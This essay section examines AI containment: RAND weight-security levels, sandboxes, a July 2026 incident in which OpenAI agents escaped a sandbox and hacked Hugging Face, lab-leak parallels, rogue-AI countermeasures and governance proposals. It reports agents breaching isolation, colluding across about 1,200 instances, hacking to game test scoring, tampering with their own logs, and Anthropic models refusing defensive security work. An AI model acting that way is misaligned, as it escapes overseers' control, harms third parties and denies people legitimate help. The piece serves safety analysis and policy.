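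This suits a laboratory that plans to test a system for two weeks and then erase it. It is harder for a laboratory that hopes to release its AI eventually, because somebody must then decide when the AI is safe. That person has to be open to a good argument for release, and so may accept a bad argument that looks just as good. The decision can rest on tests instead of what the AI says about itself, but Bostrom warned that a system that recognises a test may behave well to pass it.

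Removing the keepers' ability to release the AI also doesn't stop them from following its advice, which they may do without thinking of it as a release. An AI that finds a flaw in the software containing it doesn't need to persuade anyone (see "Does isolation hold in practice?").

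## Does isolation hold in practice?

Security engineers have decades of experience keeping intruders out of computers, but far less experience stopping a capable program from getting out. The best-known scale for judging an AI company's security focuses on intruders, particularly thieves who want a model's weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its owner's restrictions.

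### Five levels of security

The scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Sella Nevo and colleagues published by the American research organisation RAND. The report defines each security level (SL) by the attackers that a company at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers | Ordinary good practice, such as access controls and regular updates |
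| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, and outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Software that makes the weights hard to copy, and two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and four layers |
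| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, and eight layers |

RAND judged in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible". Companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it, and some of the work might take years. RAND also doubted that anyone using off-the-shelf products could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a paper from May 2026, is a first version of a detailed standard for SL5, the top level.

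RAND interviewed more than 30 experts, who largely agreed about the two lowest security levels and disagreed about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. They also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave, the idea behind the slow screen described earlier. Some considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would interfere with legitimate work and fail to stop theft.

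These levels measure containment only indirectly. Defences that stop a thief from taking the weights also make it harder for a model to send its own weights out. But the model is already inside the system and has whatever access its work requires, so it is more like a disloyal employee than an outside thief. It can also do harm without moving its weights, by attacking other computers from where it is running.

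### Sandboxes and air gaps

A sandbox restricts what a program can do, but the computer it runs on is usually connected to others, and its operators choose which connections to allow. If the software at the other end of a permitted connection has a flaw, the program may be able to reach much further than the operators intended. An "air-gapped" machine avoids this risk because it has no network connection.

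An air gap is still not perfect isolation, since people have to bring data in and take results out. RAND lists access to air-gapped networks among 38 ways attackers might steal weights. At SL5 it therefore wants rules that would stop even authorised staff from carrying large amounts of data out of the room. It makes an exception for models in everyday use, because customers normally reach them over the internet. A company can air-gap a model during testing, but not while selling online access to it.

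Testing behind an air gap is also inconvenient because agents often need to install software as they work. A sandbox with one permitted connection lets them do so, and OpenAI was using such a sandbox in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. The main one was an internal research model the company never intended to release, and it also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released that month. OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated". The models had no direct internet access, only a connection to an internal service for installing software packages.

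Through that connection, the models reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also got into four accounts on other services.

Hugging Face's security team and AI agents detected the intrusion and stopped it on the company's systems. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose model was responsible. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI learned of its models' role only after this disclosure. An alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on 19 July. By then OpenAI's agents had spent several days attacking the company's own network and had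 gained full control of a group of research computers. OpenAI connected the two attacks on 20 July and announced its involvement the next day.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent communicating with others and reaching the internet, though it should not have been able to do either. On 5 July, after an outage, security staff closed the weaknesses they had found, but the people leading the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet.

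Another unreleased OpenAI model left its sandbox that summer and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. OpenAI had described the incident a day before the Hugging Face announcement. It paused the model.

### OpenAI's response and the outside review

OpenAI deactivated the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, encrypted it and restricted access to it. The company also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. It began building more isolated sandboxes, with network controls meant to prevent a single breach from being enough to give a model internet access. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must now pause the flagged activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm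 is false.

OpenAI also invited three outside researchers, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and their main reason for attacking seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. The attack was unnecessary, because they already had answers that OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted, but they wrongly believed that it would also check how they had got them.

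In a summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Some tampered with records of their own actions, mostly in small tests that were easy to notice. Others refused to join the attack because they recognised it as unauthorised hacking.

Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI for their review, and their agreement with the company excluded the question of whether its safeguards worked. They had so much material that they relied on AI agents to analyse it, including one that had taken part in the attack. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), they do not think this agent misled them but cannot confirm it. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) called the details of the incident scary and the limits of the investigation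 terrifying.

Cotra told Axios that companies that only secure their test environments are fighting a "losing battle" because the agents will be much more capable in six months. She also wants developers to remove the agents' motive to cheat, and wants common rules that are enforced (see "Would companies and governments keep a capable AI contained?").

### What the incident is evidence of

The incident is strong evidence against the kind of isolation OpenAI was using. The company had tested the sandbox beforehand and believed it worked. The models that got out were excellent at hacking but not superhuman in every field, and a more capable system would presumably have escaped more easily.

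Agents had already been getting around their isolation in May and June, before the hacking test, during training runs in which many of the tasks gave them no permission to use the internet or talk to one another. The test made the problem worse because OpenAI had asked the models to hack and had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products. OpenAI later found that the usual instructions and software around ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the company's systems during this test.

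In early July, OpenAI's staff closed the openings they knew about, but within days the agents had found others. This failed repair supports the first premise of the argument that a superior mind would escape, which is that it finds options the people containing it cannot foresee.

LeCun argues that an AI would have no drive to dominate, and nothing in the reports suggests that these agents had one. But they still broke out, because something outside looked useful for passing a test. Bostrom expected almost any goal to give an AI this kind of reason to escape. BoMAI's designers had tried to remove it by ensuring that nothing outside the room could raise the agent's reward.

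Having many agents also helped the attack, much as daily appeals would help an AI trying to persuade its keepers. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent one in a thousand chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 70%. If the agents can communicate, the one that succeeds can tell the rest. The attack could therefore succeed even though most of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recorded led nowhere.

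The incident did not test full physical isolation, however. A model on an air-gapped machine would have had no permitted connection to misuse, and neither OpenAI's account nor the reviewers' reports a comparable escape from one. The incident also does not show that a capable AI is unstoppable once it gets out. Hugging Face defended itself with an openly available model from the Chinese company Z.ai, after Anthropic's models had refused much of the work on safety grounds. It is uncertain how much the defenders did to stop the agents, because Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July and could not determine why.

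### Escapes from high-security laboratories

Biologists have practised containment for much longer than AI companies have. They grade laboratories from biosafety level 1 to level 4 and use sealed rooms, filtered air and protective clothing at the upper levels, but pathogens still escape. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) counts 70 reported leaks between 1901 and 2024, of which 56 led to cases in the community and 29 to deaths.

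The virus that causes SARS escaped from high-containment laboratories six times in 2003 and 2004, once in Singapore, once in Taipei and four times at the same laboratory in Beijing. The Taipei laboratory was at level 4, the highest. A scientist there who was in a hurry to travel cleaned up a spill badly, became infected and flew to a conference. In Beijing, a student who did not work with the virus caught it and passed it to her mother, who died, and to a nurse, who infected five more people. The authorities quarantined at least 747 people and stopped the outbreak.

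In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus leaked from a damaged drain at Pirbright, the only site in Britain with permission to store it. The outbreak led to the slaughter of 1,578 animals and cost an estimated £200 million. People at the site had long known about the damaged pipes, and one team at OpenAI had similarly seen agents on the internet in May, but in both cases nobody with the power to act on the weakness did so in time.

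Most laboratory accidents are less dramatic. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a study of 309 incidents from 2000 to 2021, 69.3% of which resulted from staff errors in following procedures. American laboratories reported 639 possible releases of dangerous agents between 2004 and 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Only 11 involved an infection, and none of those infections was fatal or spread to another person. Containment can therefore fail often in small ways and still prevent most of the harm, as long as other defences stop what escapes.

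That is some comfort for AI developers, but AI differs from a virus in several ways. A capable AI might look for flaws like the broken drain and behave well during an inspection, which a virus does not do. Laboratory accidents show how often people make mistakes when nothing is trying to exploit them, and a capable AI might exploit mistakes that would otherwise have done no harm. Each new AI model may also be better at escaping than the last, while a virus kept in a freezer does not become more dangerous. Finally, an infected person takes days to fall ill, which gives doctors time to trace contacts, but software can copy itself across the world much faster.

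Other differences make an AI easier to contain than a virus. A virus needs only living hosts, which are everywhere, but a large model needs powerful computers and electricity. No laboratory can pause a virus after it has infected somebody, whereas a model's operators can pause it, record everything it sends and restore it from a copy.

### After an escape

OpenAI stopped the agents still active in July by ending their runs. Its accounts describe agents acting on other companies' servers but don't mention any copy of a model running there. If the weights had been copied to computers elsewhere, OpenAI could not have stopped the copies by switching off all its own computers.

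Vermeer (2025), in the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers a far worse case, in which the AI has spread around the world or soon will, can keep running without human maintenance, and threatens people on a catastrophic scale. Vermeer examines three responses that the United States might in theory carry out alone and at short notice.

The first is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the resulting electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

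15,000,000 / 100,000 = 150 explosions.

Even then the AI might survive, because ordinary buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal walls would cut the pulse to a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may be well shielded. The pulses could also cripple the power grids that people would need to fight back, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

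Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage but would still disrupt finance, public safety and much else. It would also be very hard, because the internet was designed to keep working when parts of it fail, and the companies that carry most of its traffic are spread over many countries. The United States would have more influence over the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters there. But if those servers were shut down, most name lookups would keep working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Vermeer thinks physically disconnecting the whole internet in time would be impossible, because it has more than 1,000 exchange points and about 600 undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. A successful shutdown would slow the AI's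 spread without removing it, and people would have to organise the removal without the internet.

Vermeer's third option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. Some, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would multiply and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. Others would hunt for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Nobody has built either kind for this purpose, and they might fail against a sophisticated opponent or get out of control themselves.

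Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments should focus on preventing such an escape and plan together before a crisis. This supports part of Musk's claim, since people might well be unable to recapture a superhuman AI that had already spread. It also makes early containment more valuable. Vermeer leaves out smaller measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, but expects them to be better wherever people can identify the computers involved.

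Identifying the source of an attack by AI agents may take time. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior American officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and one of their main needs was to find out who was behind it. Hugging Face had the same difficulty in July. It could tell that an AI agent had broken in, but the public learned whose it was only five days after the first disclosure, when OpenAI came forward. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) advises developers to prepare rapid and flexible containment measures in advance.

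## Would companies and governments keep a capable AI contained?

By late 2026, AI companies were selling agents that could read email, browse the web, send messages and buy things through whatever accounts the customer connected. A machine sealed in a guarded room can't do these things. Each new connection makes an agent more useful and gives it another way to affect the world. Customers save more time with an agent that can pay for a flight than with one that can only recommend it, so a cautious company risks losing customers to a less cautious one. BoMAI's concrete room and Guillotine's seven administrators protect people only if the AI's owner wants to use them.

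Some developers publish their model weights for anyone to download. Customers like these models because they are cheap and can run privately. They can also be useful in a crisis, and Hugging Face relied on one to defend itself in July. But developers can't recall weights they have published. If researchers find a dangerous ability six months after release, the developer can only issue a warning, since it can't switch off other people's copies or see what they do with them. A company that offers its model only online can withdraw it the same day.

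Downloadable models also limit how long one company's caution can matter. The best of them are some months behind the strongest closed models, so if a company contains a new system, people may be able to download something similar within a year.

In a passage quoted in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, Amodei, writing from inside the industry, also expects the commercial race to make it increasingly hard for companies to focus on the risk of AI acting on its own. "I believe the only solution is legislation," he wrote.

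### Ten developers and one failure

Suppose that ten developers each have a system that must not get out, and that each has a 2% chance of failing to contain it in any given year. The chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18% in one year, and 1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87% in ten years.

The 2% is illustrative, since nobody has measured the real figure. The calculation also assumes the failures are independent. If all ten developers used the same sandbox and always failed together, the chance would be 2% in one year and 18% in ten. The truth is probably between these extremes, because companies use similar methods but don't make every mistake at the same time.

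For minor failures, 2% is clearly too low. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that within days of OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic said three of its models had hacked into three organisations during testing. Meta disclosed a similar case in early August.

The total risk also depends heavily on the least careful developer. If nine developers reduce their yearly risk to 0.2% and the tenth runs a risk of 10%, the chance of at least one failure in ten years is about 71%. If the nine became perfectly safe, that chance would fall only to 65%. A company can therefore contain its own AI very well and hardly reduce the danger to everyone else, which is why most of the proposals made in 2026 are meant to bind several companies at once.

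### Suleyman's wider sense of containment

In *The Coming Wave*, his 2023 book with Michael Bhaskar, Mustafa Suleyman defines "containment" broadly, as the ability to monitor, curtail and if necessary shut down a technology wherever people use it. That requires laws, treaties and inspections as well as secure facilities. By this definition, AI would not be contained if even one company were free to publish its model's weights, however well other laboratories secured theirs.

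Suleyman thinks history makes containment unlikely. Useful technologies have nearly always become cheaper and spread, and their inventors have seldom controlled how people used them. Nuclear weapons are the closest to an exception, but limiting them to nine states took enormous costs, scarce materials and decades of treaties. With AI, governments want an advantage over one another, companies want profits and researchers want recognition. Suleyman still concludes that people must make containment possible. He expects the alternatives to be catastrophe or a disastrous level of surveillance, which is a good reason to try but not evidence that containment will succeed.

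*Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Suleyman's "humanist superintelligence" programme at Microsoft puts human control ahead of maximum capability. "We cannot just accelerate at all costs," Suleyman said. *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) proposes systems that are superhuman in one domain, such as medicine, instead of a single system that can improve itself without end. This resembles what Bostrom calls stunting, since an AI that designs drugs may not need to know how to run a power grid. According to the news report *Microsoft AI CEO*, Suleyman also wants containment to come before alignment, so that developers limit what a system can do before they rely on its intentions.

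Microsoft is drafting a code of conduct for such systems. According to EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society’s Future* (2026), the code would forbid them from resisting shutdown, pursuing unauthorised objectives, avoiding oversight, and behaving differently when they detect an evaluation. The last rule matters most for enforcement, because testers can check the other three only if a system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

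The programme would contain some of Microsoft's systems in the ordinary sense, but only for as long as Microsoft chooses. In *Microsoft’s “Humanist” AI vs. Elon Musk’s “Inevitable” AI*, Paul Roetzer, who runs the Marketing AI Institute, doubts that the programme can survive at Microsoft, because the company has to justify its investment to shareholders while its rivals race ahead. Suleyman has said that competing at the frontier will cost "hundreds of billions of dollars" over a decade, according to Open Magazine's *Inside the Rise of Mustafa Suleyman, the Man Steering Microsoft’s AI Conscience*. Investors who have paid that much will probably want the most capable product they can get.

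### Musk's review by rivals

Musk's proposal relies on competition to make companies careful. He told The Economist that the leading AI companies should discuss safety on a call every week or two. Before releasing a model far more intelligent than any available, a company would give its competitors a week or two to test it online, without giving them a copy. If they found a serious danger and the developer ignored it, they would alert the American or Chinese government, which could limit the release.

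Musk compared this to the way the film industry rates its own films. He also cited a more recent precedent, in which the US government held back the wide release of Anthropic's Mythos model over cybersecurity risks. He said Amazon had noticed the problem and called the White House. He thinks officials lack the expertise to judge a new model, whereas competitors have the expertise and a motive to speak up.

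The motive is real, but it could distort the results. A competitor gains from delaying a rival's launch, so it may exaggerate a small fault. It may also overlook a large one if it needs the same rival's approval a month later. Beddoes, the interviewer, pointed out that the heads of these companies don't like or trust one another, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, might expect the others to steal his ideas. Musk replied that they could set aside their differences for the good of the world.

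A larger problem is that the review would start only when a company wanted to release a model. In the same interview, Musk said that Anthropic had Mythos ready in February and by July certainly had a much better model, which it could release at any time. Competitors would not have tested that model while it ran inside the company. Nor would they have tested the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

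The scheme would therefore delay the release of some systems but would not contain them before then. Compliance would be fairly easy to check because competitors would know whether they had been given access, but they would not know whether the developer had shown them its most capable version. The review would help most with downloadable models, because the week before release is the last chance to correct them.

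### Amodei's pacing

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that Musk endorsed in September, proposes slowing the whole industry down. Amodei argues for this because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because a more capable group of agents behaving like those in the July incident could do catastrophic damage. He worries that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the entire internet.

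Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares safety work on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show many of the relevant faults, so he believes that even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. He proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
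2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately. He would also use it to check the other two. Outsiders can't see what a company is training or which experiments its models are running, but an evaluator working inside the company might.

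In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei outlines a law and adds a voluntary limit for Anthropic. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

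The waiting period is a narrow form of containment that keeps a new model away from one activity for two weeks. That activity is a sensible one to restrict, since a model with bad aims could pass them on to its successors, but the wait does very little to slow progress. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and Amodei's first essay to slowing to 50. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, now thinks 85 would have been more accurate, and he wants the car to stop.

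Häggström supposes that reaching the dangerous level would take six more generations of models. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require waits of 60 to 90 days. Over six generations, those would add up to 12 to 18 months, much closer to his goal. Both totals are upper limits on the delay, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

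An evaluator inside the company could check records of which model worked on which project to see whether the company had followed the rule. The difficult cases would be ordinary jobs that also help research, such as fixing a bug in the company's training software.

Amodei still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He says democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, so his plan would slow companies only as much as he thinks is possible without letting that happen.

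### A limit on the gap

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Their reason, which Faisal (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, is that even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Musk believes much the same but concludes that people will lose control, while Altman and Brockman conclude that people should keep the gap in capability small enough to prevent it.

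*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes limits that would require companies to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each capability threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. A better model might give it one in four, for a perplexity of 4. An auditor could run this test cheaply on text the developer had never seen. But models have for years been better than people at guessing the next word, so the score does not directly show how far they exceed people at planning or persuasion. Two models with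 the same score may also differ greatly in what they can do, if one has had much more training as an agent.

Constantin points out that the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes's (2026) commentary on the post, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is fair to the proposal as it stands, since it only declares a principle. It could hold companies back at each threshold if it included a numerical limit, an inspector and a penalty.

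However, OpenAI has shown some willingness to stop. In September, it stopped training and testing its strongest models after one of its agents got out of a sandbox. Constantin quotes the company as saying this came "at a real competitive cost". A company that has accepted that disadvantage has good reason to want its competitors bound by the same rule.

### What governments have offered

Governments could bind every company in their territory, but they also compete with each other. In May 2026 the White House drafted an order that would have given the US government 90 days to examine advanced models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump delayed signing it after industry pushback and that the final version allows 30 days. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised Trump on AI, had warned him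 that the order would hurt the United States in its race with China, according to CGTN (2026). The 30-day review gives officials time to find some dangers before the public gets a model, but like Musk's review, it doesn't cover systems that a company uses only internally.

In September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence. It commits the companies to internal monitoring, outside reviews and board oversight, but it is not legally binding (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Outside reviewers could reveal that a company had broken its promises, but nobody could force it to comply.

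The United States and China have so far agreed mostly on principles. When Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen in November, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". Nobody can check compliance with that phrase until the two governments define it. For example, a general who approves every recommendation an AI makes is technically in control. Even with a definition, verification would be hard. Inspectors can count missiles, but a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever model it is running.

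In an earlier and more practical agreement, the two countries set up a hotline in September for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed it in his second essay. The hotline does not contain or slow any system, but it could help after an escape. Hugging Face did not know at first whose agents had attacked it, and a similar uncertainty between two nuclear powers would be far more dangerous.

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to negotiate a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check developers' work, and AI serves the public good. These too are principles for now, but Britain's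 AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is due to publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting.

The institute has also given the best reason to doubt that standards alone would be enough. The Straits Times reports in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) that the institute told Burnham current safety methods have "significant limitations" and no reliable proof exists that they will work on more powerful systems. Inspectors could confirm that a company had followed the agreed methods and still not know whether its AI was safe. The compact would need a rule for that case, such as keeping the system isolated until better tests exist, but Burnham has not yet proposed one.

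### Whom the rules would favour

Critics often object that such rules protect the leading companies. A large company can easily pay for auditors, secure buildings and lawyers, while the same costs might ruin a small one. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or shaping regulation to suit itself. He also says that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work without giving up commercial advantage, which a newcomer might take as an admission that the rules would protect the companies already ahead.

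The objection applies most strongly to Musk's review, since a few leading companies could recommend delaying a newcomer's product. A waiting period of equal length for everyone would keep companies in roughly their current order. A firm cap on capability would let others catch up, because the leaders would have to stop at the limit. Lawmakers can also exempt small developers, as long as the exemption ends once their models become dangerous.

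A company that keeps a superhuman AI contained and acts on its answers may gain enormous power over everyone else. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports that Altman has said he worries about control of AI ending up with a handful of companies or people. Publishing the weights would spread the power more widely, but nobody could then contain the system. Outside inspectors and a public say in what the company may ask would reduce the danger without releasing the AI, but they would also give the AI more people to try to persuade.
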